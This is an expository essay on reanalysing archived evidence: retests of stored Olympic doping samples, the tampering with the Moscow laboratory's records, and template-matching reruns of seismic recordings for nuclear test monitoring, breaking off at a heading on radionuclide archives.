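Suppose one metabolite starts at 1,000 units and halves every day, another starts at 20 units and halves every six days, and the laboratory can detect one unit. The first is detectable for about ten days and the second for about 26. If the laboratory becomes ten times more sensitive, it can detect the first for only about three more days, but the second for about 20 more. The figures are invented, and real excretion is less regular, but they show why a better instrument helps most once chemists know about a long-lasting metabolite. An athlete who stopped three weeks before the Games, expecting the drug to be detectable for only ten days, would pass a first analysis that looked for the first metabolite but fail a retest that looked for the second.

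To find such metabolites, chemists give volunteers a drug and collect their urine for weeks. *Annual Banned‐Substance Review 18th Edition* describes an experiment by Steff and colleagues in which men took a single 10 mg dose of metandienone and gave samples for up to 60 days. The researchers worked out which metabolites the body might produce and made many of them in the laboratory for comparison. They treated the urine with an enzyme that removes the sugar-like group the body attaches to a drug to help excrete it. They separated the compounds by gas chromatography and identified them by mass spectrometry, which measures the masses of molecules and their fragments. Once the metabolites are known, a laboratory can look for them in urine of any age.

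Weightlifting shows how many athletes one such discovery can expose. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* (Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) reports that the retests caught 61 weightlifters, 25 from Beijing and 36 from London. Laboratories found stanozolol or Oral Turinabol in 58 of the 61, and 34 of the 61 had won medals. In the men's under-94 kg class in London, the retests caught eight athletes, including all three medallists. Every weightlifter from Romania and Moldova at those Games tested positive.

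The 61 athletes had mostly relied on the same two drugs and the same beliefs about how long each stayed detectable. Their risks of later detection were therefore linked, and their evasion failed at about the same time. An organised programme that spreads one method of evasion among many people runs this risk. A lone violator with an unusual method is probably safer, because others have less reason to develop a test for it.

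The Beijing samples also show that a sample can pass one reanalysis and fail a later one. In 2009 laboratories retested some of them for CERA, a long-acting relative of the blood-boosting hormone EPO, as German Sport University Cologne's *IOC – Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012* records. The IOC sanctioned five athletes, including Rashid Ramzi of Bahrain, who had won gold. In 2016 it retested Beijing samples with the new steroid tests, and by March 2017 it had sanctioned another 57 athletes, according to IOC (2017).

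### Results by Games

| Games | Tests during the Games | Samples retested | Cases from retests | Cases per 100 samples retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | about 4,800 | 1,053 | 65 by August 2017 | 6.2 |
| London 2012 | about 5,000 | 2,727 | 73 (final) | 2.7 |
| Rio 2016 | — | no published figure known | 11 positive findings by March 2026 | unknown |

The Beijing total was still 65 at the end of November 2017, according to a later update from the IOC (2017). For London, the IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. It reallocated more than it withdrew because one disqualification can move several athletes up. If the winner loses the gold, the runner-up may receive it, the third-placed athlete the silver and the fourth-placed athlete the bronze.

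Retests of samples from the Rio Games had produced ten positive findings by January 2026, when the International Testing Agency (ITA) described the programme as nearly complete. Of the seven findings it announced that month, AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026) attributed four to danabol, two to Oral Turinabol and one to ostarine, which has similar effects to steroids. The only medallist among the seven was Aurimas Didzbalis of Lithuania, who won bronze in the men's 94 kg weightlifting. In March, ITA (2026) announced an eleventh finding, also for danabol, in a sample from Ragab Abdelhay Saad Abdelrazek Abdalla, who had finished fifth in the same event.

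The agency had planned to finish before the limitation period expired in the summer of 2026. No final total is known. *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping policies* (Wassong, 2026) reports that the number of Rio samples retested was not yet available in May 2026. The known rulings have gone against the athletes. They include the decision on Spac, the settlement with Volikákis, and the September 2026 decision on the wrestler Soslan Daurov, which was open to appeal.

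### What the rates can and cannot tell

The last column of the table does not show the share of Olympic athletes who doped, and the fall from 6.2 to 2.7 does not show that fewer did so in London. The main reason is that officials chose which samples to retest.

The overall violation rate in the London retests fell as testing went on because officials started with the samples they expected to yield the most violations. Before the Rio Games the IOC selected 492 London samples, and by March 2017 it had sanctioned 40 athletes from them, a rate of 8.1%. If those samples are part of the final total of 2,727, the other 2,235 produced at most 33 more violations, or 1.5%. That rate would be even lower if some of the 33 came from slow cases in the first batch. If retesting had stopped in 2016, London's violation rate would have looked higher than Beijing's.

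Retests produced 1.4 cases for every 100 original tests in Beijing and 1.5 in London, so the two Games had similar rates. The comparison is rough, because some athletes gave several samples and officials retested a much larger share of the London samples.

The later selection included countries not usually suspected of doping. The United States, Britain and Australia were among the countries with the most London samples retested, but none of the 73 violations came from their athletes. Russia had 21 and Belarus 11. Before the Tokyo Games, Australia's anti-doping agency retested 100 stored samples from potential Olympians and Paralympians and found no positives, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *No positive tests reported in the re-analysis of long-term storage samples*. If those samples had been chosen at random, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of detectable doping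 of up to about 3%.

Selective retesting raises the rates and doping that still leaves no detectable trace lowers them, but nobody knows which effect is larger. The figures are more useful as a minimum. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues report that 515 weightlifters competed at the Beijing and London Games, so the 61 retest cases amount to about 12%. Unless many of those findings were mistaken, at least roughly that share of weightlifters had doped, and the original tests caught others.

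Retests also showed that the first results were misleading. Wassong reproduces 2013 statistics showing 23 positive tests at Athens, 14 at Beijing and 11 at London, including the few retest results known by then. Sports officials cited the decline as evidence that they were containing the problem. A few years later, the stored Beijing and London samples had produced well over a hundred cases.

Olympic medal history gives the same impression. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, the 2025 simulation paper, cites a count of 134 violations that affected medals at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012. Retests of stored samples uncovered 57% of them. *Integrating Whole Blood Transcriptomic Collection Procedures Into the Current Anti-Doping Testing System* puts the share that officials identified retrospectively at 74%, which probably also includes violations revealed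 by investigations or confessions. By either figure, most of the known doping by medallists in this period came out after the medal ceremony, even though the IOC began storing samples systematically only in 2004.

### Did the retests deter anyone?

Retests have produced 11 known findings from Rio, compared with 73 from London. Any of three factors could have caused a large fall even if no athletes were deterred. The original tests in Rio already included the steroid detection method that produced most of the London cases. The number of samples retested may also differ greatly. And Rio excluded nearly all Russian track and field athletes and the whole Russian weightlifting team, while Russians accounted for more than a quarter of the London cases.

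The IOC's lists of sanctioned athletes contain some evidence in the other direction. At least seven people appear on both the Beijing and London lists, including Ilya Ilin, a Kazakh weightlifter who won gold at both Games and lost both medals. The IOC had announced the first five Beijing retest cases in November 2009, so by 2012 these seven had good reason to know that officials kept and retested samples, but they still doped. As in the simple model, stopping would not have removed the stored evidence of their first offence. They may also never have reasoned this way, or may have trusted that the drugs had left their bodies.

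Little can be inferred about the average athlete from seven people, because anyone who stopped doping because the 2009 cases frightened them would not be on the London list. To learn whether doping fell, an agency would have to use the same method to test samples from several Games, chosen at random rather than by risk or intelligence. It could remove the names first so that nobody would be punished because of the survey. Testing would use up urine that might otherwise help catch a medallist, which may be why the published programmes have targeted likely dopers instead.

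### Deadlines and small bottles

The limitation period for the Beijing and London samples was eight years, so the London programme had to stop retesting in 2020, although legal proceedings continued after that. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) extended the period to ten years for samples collected from 2015 onwards.

There isn't enough urine to retest the samples every year, so the IOC has to choose when to do it before the deadline. In 2017 the IOC said it wanted to keep most samples until close to the eight-year mark, unless a new test and good intelligence justified opening them sooner. It expected that tests for EPO, blood transfusions and growth hormone might improve in the meantime.

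Waiting to retest a sample improves detection but may do little for deterrence. Suppose a bottle holds enough for one more analysis, which would catch a doper 20% of the time after two years and 40% of the time after eight. Waiting the full eight years doubles the number of dopers caught. But with the simple model's discount factor of 0.9, the retest's deterrent effect on an athlete rises only from about 16% to 17% of the penalty's full weight, because he cares much less about a penalty eight years away. An agency that wants to deter doping should therefore retest some samples early and announce the results, while one that mainly wants a correct list of medallists should wait.

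Urine also deteriorates. Freezing slows this, and steroid metabolites are fairly stable, but proteins such as EPO are more fragile, and bacteria can alter the natural hormones in a sample before it is frozen. This is presumably why the selection of London samples took their biological condition into account. Decay usually hides a synthetic drug rather than creating the appearance of one, so it leads to more missed doping than false accusations.

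A retest uses newer chemistry but applies the rules in force when the athlete gave the sample. The London retests covered substances that were on the prohibited list in 2012, and the arbitrators judged Spac under the rules for Rio. Many athletes, for example, legally took the heart drug meldonium until WADA banned it in January 2016. A laboratory might well find it in London samples today, but the athletes broke no rule by taking it. Without this protection, athletes could be judged under rules written after they gave their samples, and a sensible athlete would object to storage altogether.

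### Traces that contamination could explain

Retests work because they are sensitive enough to detect traces of a drug, but the same concentration of a metabolite in urine can come from a large dose taken long ago or a tiny amount swallowed the day before. After ten half-lives, about a thousandth of the original amount is left (1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024). A deliberate 10 mg dose would then leave roughly the same level as 10 micrograms from a contaminated supplement whose metabolite level had just peaked.

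This ambiguity has already affected cases. *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033* reports that athletes have challenged findings in which laboratories detected only long-term metabolites. It says that contaminated medicines or supplements, or intimate contact with someone who uses the drug, could explain such findings. LGD-4033 is the muscle-building drug for which Volikákis tested positive, though he accepted the consequences. The paper proposes a minor metabolite as a sign of recent intake, which could help laboratories distinguish doping from accidental exposure. Laboratories could apply such a test to stored samples years later, so an archive can also help to clear an athlete.

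Clenbuterol raised the problem on a larger scale. The drug builds muscle in livestock and people, and some farmers in China and elsewhere have illegally given it to animals. In 2017 the German broadcaster ARD revealed that the Beijing retests had found traces of clenbuterol in samples from several countries, including some from Jamaican sprinters. The IOC confirmed such findings and said the levels were low enough to be consistent with eating contaminated meat. WADA had found no pattern pointing to deliberate use, and the IOC did not pursue the cases.

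That decision was probably right, but it satisfied no one. Some of the athletes may have doped months earlier, and the innocent ones would have had a hard time proving their innocence. A person who tests positive today can send a supplement to a laboratory or produce a restaurant receipt, but eight years later that evidence is gone. This is a good argument for having a limitation period, even though it lets some violators escape. It is also an argument for publishing in advance how agencies will treat very low levels, since dropping cases privately looks like a cover-up when journalists discover it.

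### What a late ruling can repair

Reassigning medals does not help an athlete whom a doper kept out of a final. Ivet Lalova of Bulgaria, the athlete with the ostarine finding, reached the women's 200 metres final in Rio. Ella Nelson of Australia was the fastest runner who didn't qualify, and AP notes that the 200 metres was the only Olympic event of her career. Even a successful case against Lalova would not let Nelson run in that final.

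A reallocated medal can also go to another athlete who doped but has not yet been caught. In the women's 800 metres in London, the Russian winner lost her gold medal in 2017, and her compatriot Ekaterina Guliyev, who had come third, moved up to silver. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later disqualified Guliyev's results too, according to Athletics Illustrated's *Russian doper Ekaterina Guliyev about to lose Olympic silver medal*. That put Pamela Jelimo of Kenya in line for the silver and Alysia Montaño of the United States for the bronze. Some dopers can no longer be penalised when they are detected. One of the London findings concerned the Russian wrestler Besik Kudukhov, a silver medallist who had since died.

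Sports organisations outlast athletes' careers, however, so national officials who had tolerated doping could still lose something after their athletes retired. In 2017 the International Weightlifting Federation suspended nine national federations for a year because each had three or more retest violations from Beijing and London. It later limited how many athletes each country could send to the Tokyo Games according to its doping record since 2008, and allowed only two places to federations with 20 or more violations. But this meant a clean young lifter could miss the Olympics because others in his country had doped when he was a child.

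### The Moscow laboratory

Reanalysis is possible only if the samples and records survive. In Russia's doping scheme, the people in charge of them were among the violators. Wassong names the Russian government, the national anti-doping agency and the domestic intelligence service as central participants. The Moscow laboratory, which WADA had accredited to test athletes, protected the scheme by reporting positive samples as negative.

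The Moscow laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, understood better than most what later tests might find. In 2012 he and his colleague Timofei Sobolevsky published research on new long-term metabolites of Oral Turinabol, which helped laboratories detect the drug long after an athlete had stopped taking it. Retests of the London samples later found the drug in many Russian athletes.

In December 2014, after ARD broadcast allegations of systematic doping in Russia, WADA told the Moscow laboratory to keep its stored samples for inspection. According to the independent commission that WADA appointed to investigate, Rodchenkov had 1,417 of them destroyed shortly before the inspectors arrived, so they can never be reanalysed.

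The urine was gone, but the laboratory had kept a database of its tests and, on other computers, the raw output of its instruments. Analysts had often recorded a suspicious first result before the laboratory reported the sample as clean, so the internal records could contradict the official ones. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a 2015 copy of the database, with tests going back to January 2012. It pointed to many suspicious samples, but WADA still lacked most of the raw instrument data and would struggle to prove without it that a particular athlete had doped.

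In September 2018 WADA reinstated Russia's suspended anti-doping agency on condition that the Russian authorities hand over the laboratory's records by the end of the year. They missed the deadline, and WADA's experts copied the data in Moscow in January 2019.

The investigators compared the two copies of the records and found that hundreds of suspicious findings in the 2015 copy were missing from the 2019 one. Someone had also deleted or altered the matching instrument files and PDF reports. According to WADA's November 2019 account, some of the changes were made in 2016 or 2017 and others in December 2018 and January 2019, after Russia had agreed to surrender the records. Those responsible had set computer clocks back to disguise when they made changes, and had planted invented messages to support the official Russian story that Rodchenkov and his associates had falsified results to extort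 money from athletes.

A mismatch between two copies shows that someone changed at least one of them, but not which. The older copy had come from a whistleblower, and Rodchenkov had by then fled to the United States and become the chief witness against the scheme, so it was reasonable to ask whether someone had doctored it. Computer forensics experts answered this by recovering deleted files and finding signs of the altered clocks in the system that Russia itself had handed over. A cryptographic commitment from 2015 would have shown more quickly whether the older copy was genuine. In April 2019 WADA also collected 2,262 stored samples from the laboratory, which gave it physical evidence to test where the records were incomplete.

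WADA imposed four years of sanctions on Russia in December 2019, including a ban on its flag and anthem at major championships. A year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport reduced the period to two years. The cases against individuals took much longer. Athletics authorities had concluded 66 of them by November 2025, and a year later the arbitrators sanctioned four Russian rowers, partly on the basis of the laboratory's data.

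### Who should hold the archive

The Russian cases allow an unusually direct comparison between samples held outside Russian control and samples held in Moscow. Retests of the samples from the London Olympics, which were outside Russian control, led to 21 violations by Russian athletes. In Moscow, the people with the most to hide controlled access to the samples. Laboratories could have applied the same tests to both collections, so the difference in outcome had little to do with chemistry.

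Moving samples abroad helps only if the bottles contain the urine collected at the test. At the Sochi Winter Games of 2014, which Russia hosted, members of the scheme opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles at night and replaced athletes' urine with clean urine collected months before. No steroid test, however sensitive, can find a drug in clean urine, but investigators found evidence of the swap by checking the stored samples for tampering. Richard McLaren, the Canadian lawyer whom WADA appointed to investigate, reported scratches inside the bottle caps and salt levels in the urine that no healthy person could produce.

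International bodies, like governments, can be poor custodians of an archive if bad news in it would hurt them. An independent report in 2020 found that the International Weightlifting Federation had delayed telling 18 Azerbaijani athletes about their violations, which allowed them to win medals in 2013, and had not properly followed up positive tests from 21 Turkish lifters. The investigators also found evidence of 130 unprocessed samples, as Kolliari-Turner and colleagues recount. The federation had a conflict of interest because it was supposed to police its sport, but every scandal threatened the sport's place in the Olympics.

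Penalties for missing records are more likely to work if they reach the people who decide whether to delete them. After the samples and data disappeared, the penalties fell largely on Russian sport as a whole, including athletes who had done nothing wrong. A doper whose file somebody had deleted might be barred from competing under the Russian flag for two years but keep his medals and avoid a ban. For him and for an official who had promised to protect him, the deletion could still be worth it.

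A second copy is a more dependable safeguard than a penalty. The 2015 copy worked because it predated the deletions and was held by someone the editors could not control. But it existed only because one insider took it and decided to pass it on, and it lacked most of the instrument data that would have made individual cases easier to prove. An organisation that planned for this problem would regularly send complete copies to an outside custodian, starting before anyone was under suspicion.

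Physical samples are harder to protect because a laboratory can divide urine but not copy it. The A and B bottles normally go to the same laboratory, so a dishonest director can destroy both. Storing the B bottle in another country would cost more and complicate the paperwork, but it would have left WADA with samples to test after December 2014.

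## Experiments that rerun old seismic recordings

Seismic recordings avoid two of the problems with stored urine samples. They can be copied and reanalysed without being used up, and stations in neighbouring countries record an underground explosion without the tester's consent, so the tester can't destroy the evidence. Over the past two decades, seismologists have reanalysed years of old recordings with newer methods, mostly to study earthquakes. Their results give some idea of how much the first analysis misses.

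### The standard detector

The ground is never completely still, so software needs a rule for when a movement is large enough to count as the arrival of a seismic wave. The standard detector divides the average size of the movement over a short recent window (the short-term average) by the average over a much longer one (the long-term average), and reports an arrival when the ratio passes a threshold. Schaff and Waldhauser (2010), in *One Magnitude Unit Reduction in Detection Threshold by Cross Correlation*, used typical settings, with windows of one second and one minute and a threshold of 3.2. If the ground has been moving by 2 nanometres on average and then moves by 7 for a second, the ratio rises to about 3.4 and the detector reports an arrival.

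A detection at one station could come from a passing train, so software looks for arrivals at several stations that a single event could explain. The International Data Centre in Vienna does this with data from the International Monitoring System. Its analysts then check the automatic results and issue the official list, the Reviewed Event Bulletin. According to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026), about 60% of the events in the bulletin start from the automatic list, and analysts find the rest in other ways.

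The standard detector works on a signal of any shape, which is useful because nobody knows what kind of event will come next. But because it ignores shape, it misses signals that barely raise the average. Kitov estimates that the bulletin for a large area around western China is complete only down to about magnitude 4, even though it lists more than 5,000 events there since 2003.

### Matching a known signal

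Two events at nearly the same place send waves through the same rock to the same station, so their recordings can agree in fine detail. Template matching looks for this agreement. Gibbons and Ringdal (2006), in *The detection of low magnitude seismic events using array-based waveform correlation*, measure it with the correlation coefficient:

C = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

The template is a series of N measurements of ground movement at equal intervals, where xᵢ is the i-th measurement, and yᵢ is the i-th of the N measurements in the stretch of recording being compared with it. Σ means the sum over all N. The products on the top line add up when x and y tend to be positive together and negative together, and mostly cancel when the two shapes are unrelated. Dividing by the size of both signals keeps C between −1 and 1, so without noise even a copy of the template a thousandth of its size would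 score 1.

In this small invented example, an event one-tenth the size of the template lies in noise of about its own strength.

| Measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 10 | −20 | 30 | −10 | −30 | 20 |
| Weak event | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Noise | 2 | −1 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Recording (weak event plus noise) | 3 | −3 | 1 | 2 | −5 | 3 |
| Another stretch, with louder noise and no event | 3 | 5 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

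The last two rows have the same average absolute value, 2.8, so the standard detector can't tell them apart, but template matching can. For the recording with the event, the products add up to 310, so C is 310/√(2,800 × 57), or about 0.78. For the other stretch, C is about −0.03.

Six measurements would be far too few for a real search. Random noise would score 0.78 or more about once in 50 tries, so a detector making 20 comparisons a second would raise a false alarm every few seconds. With 400 independent measurements, scores from noise alone typically differ from zero by only about 0.05. A signal a quarter as strong as the noise would raise the average movement by just 3%, but it would score about 0.24, nearly five times the typical score from noise.

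The same sums also give the hidden event's size relative to the template. The scaling factor is approximately α = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ², which here is 310/2,800, or 0.11, compared with a true value of 0.1.

Seismologists usually express the size of a seismic event as a magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the amplitude of the ground movement, corrected for distance. The correction is the same for two events at the same place recorded at the same station, so their magnitudes differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their amplitudes, and a tenfold difference in amplitude is one magnitude unit. Schaff and Waldhauser matched two earthquakes of magnitudes 5.8 and 2.5, whose amplitudes differed about 2,000-fold.

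One unit of magnitude corresponds to an even larger difference in yield. *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions* (Schaff, Kim and Richards, 2012) uses the relation m = 4.25 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y for North Korea's test site, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. By this relation, a method that lowers the detection threshold by one unit can find explosions with about one-twentieth of the yield.

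Many monitoring stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over an area, and combining the scores from all the sensors makes even smaller signals detectable. Gibbons and Ringdal shrank a known signal and added it to real noise. Template matching on one sensor found signals about 0.7 magnitude units smaller than the standard detector could find with the whole array. Matching on every sensor lowered the limit by another 0.4 units. With both steps, the smallest detectable signal was about 13 times smaller than with the standard detector.

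### How much the reruns added

The most direct evidence on nuclear monitoring comes from trials in which experienced analysts reviewed the new detections under the International Data Centre's rules. Kitov reports that these trials added 50% to 70% to the number of events in the official bulletin. His other 2026 paper, *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025*, gives a range of 50% to 100%.

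*Comprehensive recovery of a weak aftershock sequence in the North Atlantic* (2017) describes a trial that covered 36 hours of the sequence. The first round of template matching produced 84 candidates, from which the analyst built 54 acceptable events. Further rounds raised the total to 64 events, 67% more than the bulletin had. About a third of the first candidates did not lead to an acceptable event, which shows why the analyst's review matters. But an analyst may also reject genuine events, because template matching can find signals too weak to see. In this trial, he classed four candidates as marginal because he couldn't see their signals.

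Reviewing a long list of candidate events takes a lot of work. *International Data Centre* (2012) describes a rerun of recordings of the aftershocks of the great 2012 Sumatra earthquake that produced 2,763 new candidates, of which analysts checked a random sample of about 10%. This is a sensible compromise for a large archive, because a sample of that size can estimate the share of genuine events on the whole list to within about six percentage points, though it can't identify which of the unchecked candidates are genuine.

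These trials mostly used aftershocks, which suit the method unusually well because many similar events happen close together. Schaff and Waldhauser tested it more broadly, on earthquakes at Parkfield in California and on nearly 19,000 events in and around China. They compared template matching with a simulation of the data centre's standard procedure, using the same distant stations for both, and checked the results against detailed earthquake catalogues.

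The largest of these reruns covered all the recordings that Southern California's seismic network made from 2008 to 2017. In *Searching for hidden earthquakes in Southern California*, Ross, Trugman and colleagues (2019) compared these recordings with templates from nearly 284,000 known earthquakes, using 200 graphics processors. Earlier studies had usually covered only days or weeks because the computation took so long.

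| Recordings | Events from standard processing | Events from template matching | Check on the new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic aftershocks | about 38 | 64 | analyst review |
| Parkfield | 140 | 1,357 | detailed local catalogue |
| China | 8,358 | 12,902 | national catalogue |
| Southern California | about 180,000 | 1.81 million | automatic threshold |

The tenfold gains at Parkfield and in Southern California are about what we would expect from lowering the detection threshold by one magnitude unit, because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit down. Schaff and Waldhauser's estimates of how far the threshold fell ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 units at Parkfield and from 0.3 to 1.7 in China, depending on the measure. The measure they considered most robust gave 0.9 for both.

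Some of the new events are false. Schaff and Waldhauser ran the same search on noise from just before each earthquake and estimated a false-alarm rate that implies about 70 of the 1,357 Parkfield detections were false. The Southern California total depends on the cut-off researchers chose. SCEDC's *The QTM Seismicity Catalog*, the public release of the data, sets it at 9.5 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the scores usually vary. A stricter cut-off would give a shorter, more reliable list.

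Template matching also missed about 15% of the Chinese events that the standard detector found, so a rerun should add to the first list, not replace it. In *Broad-scale applicability of correlation detectors to China seismicity*, the original account of the Chinese test, David Schaff expected the method to become more useful as archives grew.

### A search for a North Korean test

Researchers at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, tried the method on nuclear explosions. They took several seconds of signal from North Korea's first test, in October 2006, and searched for similar signals in recordings from January 2006 to June 2009. The recordings came from a single array at Matsushiro in Japan, about 950 km from the test site. *Seismic Monitoring of the North Korea Nuclear Test Site* (Gibbons and Ringdal, 2012) reports that the search clearly detected the second test, in May 2009,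 with no false alarms.

The international network had already detected both tests, so the search revealed nothing new about North Korea. But it did improve on the first analysis at Matsushiro. The automatic software had estimated the signals' direction incorrectly there, so the array had contributed nothing to the first automatic location estimates.

The claim of no false alarms also depends on the threshold. An earlier version of the study, NORSAR's *Seismic Monitoring of the North Korea Nuclear Test Site* (2010), expresses each score as a multiple of the usual scatter in the scores. At a threshold of 14, the search made two detections, the 2006 test matching itself and the 2009 test. At 10 it made seven, five of them unwanted. At 8 it made 88, and at 5 it made 3,632, nearly three a day. The researchers preferred 10 as a working threshold because a future test might resemble the template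 less closely, so five false alarms in three and a half years is a better guide to what to expect in practice than zero. If the noise had followed a bell curve, its scores would almost never have reached 10, so a threshold calculated on that assumption would produce far more false alarms than expected.

Even the seven detections depended on a further check. If a wave comes from the same direction as the template's wave, the score peaks at the same moment on every sensor in the array. Otherwise the peaks fall at slightly different moments, and the software rejects the match. Without this check, the software would have reported 2,496 detections at the threshold of 10, many of them due to gaps and spikes in the data.

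One of the five unwanted detections fell in March 2006, seven months before North Korea's first announced test. The researchers saw no signal in the Matsushiro recording. They obtained archived recordings for the same period from two other stations and found no evidence of an event near the test site. This check was possible only because other institutions had kept their data.

To find out how small a test the method could detect, the researchers shrank the signals of both explosions and added a copy to every 20 minutes of the recordings. With the 2006 template and a threshold of 10, they detected 95% of the shrunken 2009 signals down to about magnitude 3.0, and half of them at about 2.6. The shrunken 2006 signals were easier to detect, but that comparison was unfair because the template was the same signal.

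Magnitude 3.0 corresponds to about 20 tons of TNT in hard rock, by the relation between magnitude and yield given above. A tester could hide a larger explosion by decoupling it, which means setting it off in a large cavity to weaken the signal. Kitov says that long, tunnel-like cavities weaken the signal by a factor of five to ten and that spherical ones work better. With a tenfold reduction, an explosion of about 460 tons would also register as magnitude 3.0. Template matching therefore helps the detecting side about as much as a tunnel-like cavity helps the tester, provided the cavity doesn't also change the shape of the signal.

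Gibbons and Ringdal's 2006 paper describes a small test of this with chemical explosives. Engineers had set off eight charges in underground chambers in central Sweden, and standard processing detected only one. Searching the recordings with a template from one of the larger explosions detected all eight, including a 500 kg charge that left no visible signal. In more than two years of recordings, every detection with this template matched a confirmed explosion. The three chambers were within 200 metres of one another, so the test was close to a best case for the method.

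By 2013, NORSAR was comparing incoming data with templates from the earlier North Korean tests in real time (NORSAR 2013). As with the steroid tests at the Rio Olympics, this leaves less to find in a later rerun. However, Kitov writes that the official bulletin still leaves out the extra events from the reviewed trials, although they met the data centre's own criteria.

### The need for a nearby template

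Template matching can find only events similar to its templates. Ross and colleagues report that their templates generally matched earthquakes within 100 to 200 metres. At Parkfield, the two events in most matching pairs were within a kilometre of each other. Kitov allows several kilometres between template and event for stations in the same region, and tens of kilometres for very distant stations.

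These figures differ partly because of wavelength. According to a rule of thumb that Gibbons and Ringdal cite, events with nearly identical signals lie within a quarter of a wavelength of each other. A wave that vibrates 15 times a second and travels at 6 km a second has a wavelength of 400 metres, so the limit is 100 metres. For a wave that vibrates once a second and travels at 8 km a second, the limit is 2 km. Fast vibrations fade with distance, so distant stations mostly record slow ones. Signals at these stations can therefore match even when the events are farther apart, but the stations miss the smallest events.

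A state that tests once at a new site, far from any recorded earthquake or explosion, is therefore fairly safe from this method until another is recorded nearby. Ross and colleagues suggest that deep learning could supply templates in places that lack them. A neural network can learn from many labelled recordings what arriving waves generally look like, so it doesn't need an example from the same spot. But there are few recordings of explosions to train it on, so it might be much better at finding earthquakes than explosions.

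The archive must also contain the waveforms themselves. Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues (2004), in *Lop Nor Revisited*, used old recordings to locate more precisely 19 underground nuclear tests that China carried out between 1976 and 1996. By matching waveforms, they measured differences in arrival times to about a hundredth of a second. For some older tests they had no digital waveforms, only arrival times that analysts had noted down, which were less precise. Still, for four of the explosions, the results cast doubt on earlier conclusions about which shaft China had used.

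An official Chinese history lists a nuclear test on 13 September 1979, but no station outside China is known to have recorded a signal from it, so there was nothing to reanalyse. Waldhauser and colleagues couldn't say whether the test took place underground or in the atmosphere.

### Noise that resembles the signal

Template matching works best when the noise is random. In computer-generated noise, Kitov writes, a template can detect an exact copy of itself with about a tenth of the noise's amplitude. Real noise contains waves from other earthquakes, which have travelled through some of the same rock and can look much like the signal. After a very large earthquake, waves from the aftershocks overlap and hide one another. On 30 July 2025, the day after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in Russia, the official bulletin listed more than 800 events in the region. Kitov describes the overlapping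 noise as the main obstacle to finding more.

A state might try to exploit this by testing during an earthquake. According to *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes* (Carmichael, 2025), the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that earthquakes could not effectively mask explosions. Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, checked that conclusion. Few recordings contain both an explosion and an earthquake, and simulating an explosion's fast vibrations involves too many unknowns. So the researchers took real recordings of explosions in Nevada, scaled them down to imitate smaller ones, and added them to recordings of earthquakes.

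Template matching detected a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time in ordinary background noise, but 37% of the time when the explosion's signal overlapped with an earthquake's, according to a conference abstract by Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz. *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (Seismological Society of America, 2025) reports that the earthquake was within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 km away. Natural events in earthquake swarms can also hide one another, and their detection rate fell from 92% to 16%.

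Accidental overlaps would probably make little difference to a monitoring network. If ten earthquakes a day were close and strong enough to interfere, and each spoiled detection for 200 seconds, together they would cover about 2% of the day. The average detection rate for an explosion at a random time would fall only from 97% to about 96%. The danger is a tester who keeps a device ready and fires it as soon as an earthquake begins. He would still have a 37% chance of being detected by this method alone, and Carmichael thinks it unlikely that an earthquake could completely hide an explosion, since inspectors also look for radioactive traces and other evidence. The stored recording also contains the explosion's waves, which a later method might separate from the earthquake's.

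### Finding a signal is not identifying its cause

A match suggests that something near the template's source shook the ground in a similar way, but it doesn't prove that the cause was the same. One of the unwanted detections in the North Korean search was an earthquake in April 2007 that was much closer to the Japanese array than the test site is. The earthquake lay almost exactly on the line between the two, so its waves reached the array from nearly the same direction as those from the nuclear test and travelled through the same rock near the array. It therefore passed both the matching test and the check on direction.

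Seismologists can also distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing the sideways-shaking waves with the first pressure waves. The sideways-shaking waves are usually relatively stronger in an earthquake, because rock slides along a fault, whereas an explosion pushes outwards in all directions. But analysts have to measure both kinds of wave, and a signal that only template matching can find may be too weak for that. Lowering the detection threshold therefore adds many events that nobody can classify with confidence.

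The time of day is a weaker clue. Quarries usually blast during working hours, but Schaff and colleagues found what was probably a quarry blast in northeastern China at four in the morning. Seismic waves alone also can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. The disputes over alleged nuclear tests in North Korea in 2010 and at Lop Nur in 2020 both involve this difficulty of explaining a detected event.

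Template matching can sometimes help with identification too. On 16 August 1997 a small seismic event occurred in the Kara Sea, near Russia's old nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya. Some people suspected a secret test in breach of the treaty Russia had signed 11 months earlier. Analysts used the event's signal as a template and found a second, much weaker event about four hours later. The standard detector had barely registered it at an array on Spitsbergen and had missed it at a more distant one in Norway. Schaff and Waldhauser regard the second event as very strong evidence that the first was an earthquake. Nuclear tests that small are not known to have aftershocks, and the collapse of an underground cavity would have produced a very different waveform.

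## Disputed nuclear tests re-examined from the record

Some kinds of radioactive atoms form in quantity only when atomic nuclei split, so finding them can show that an explosion was nuclear. Seismic waves can't show this, which is why the treaty's monitoring network also has stations that sample the air.

### What survives in a radionuclide archive

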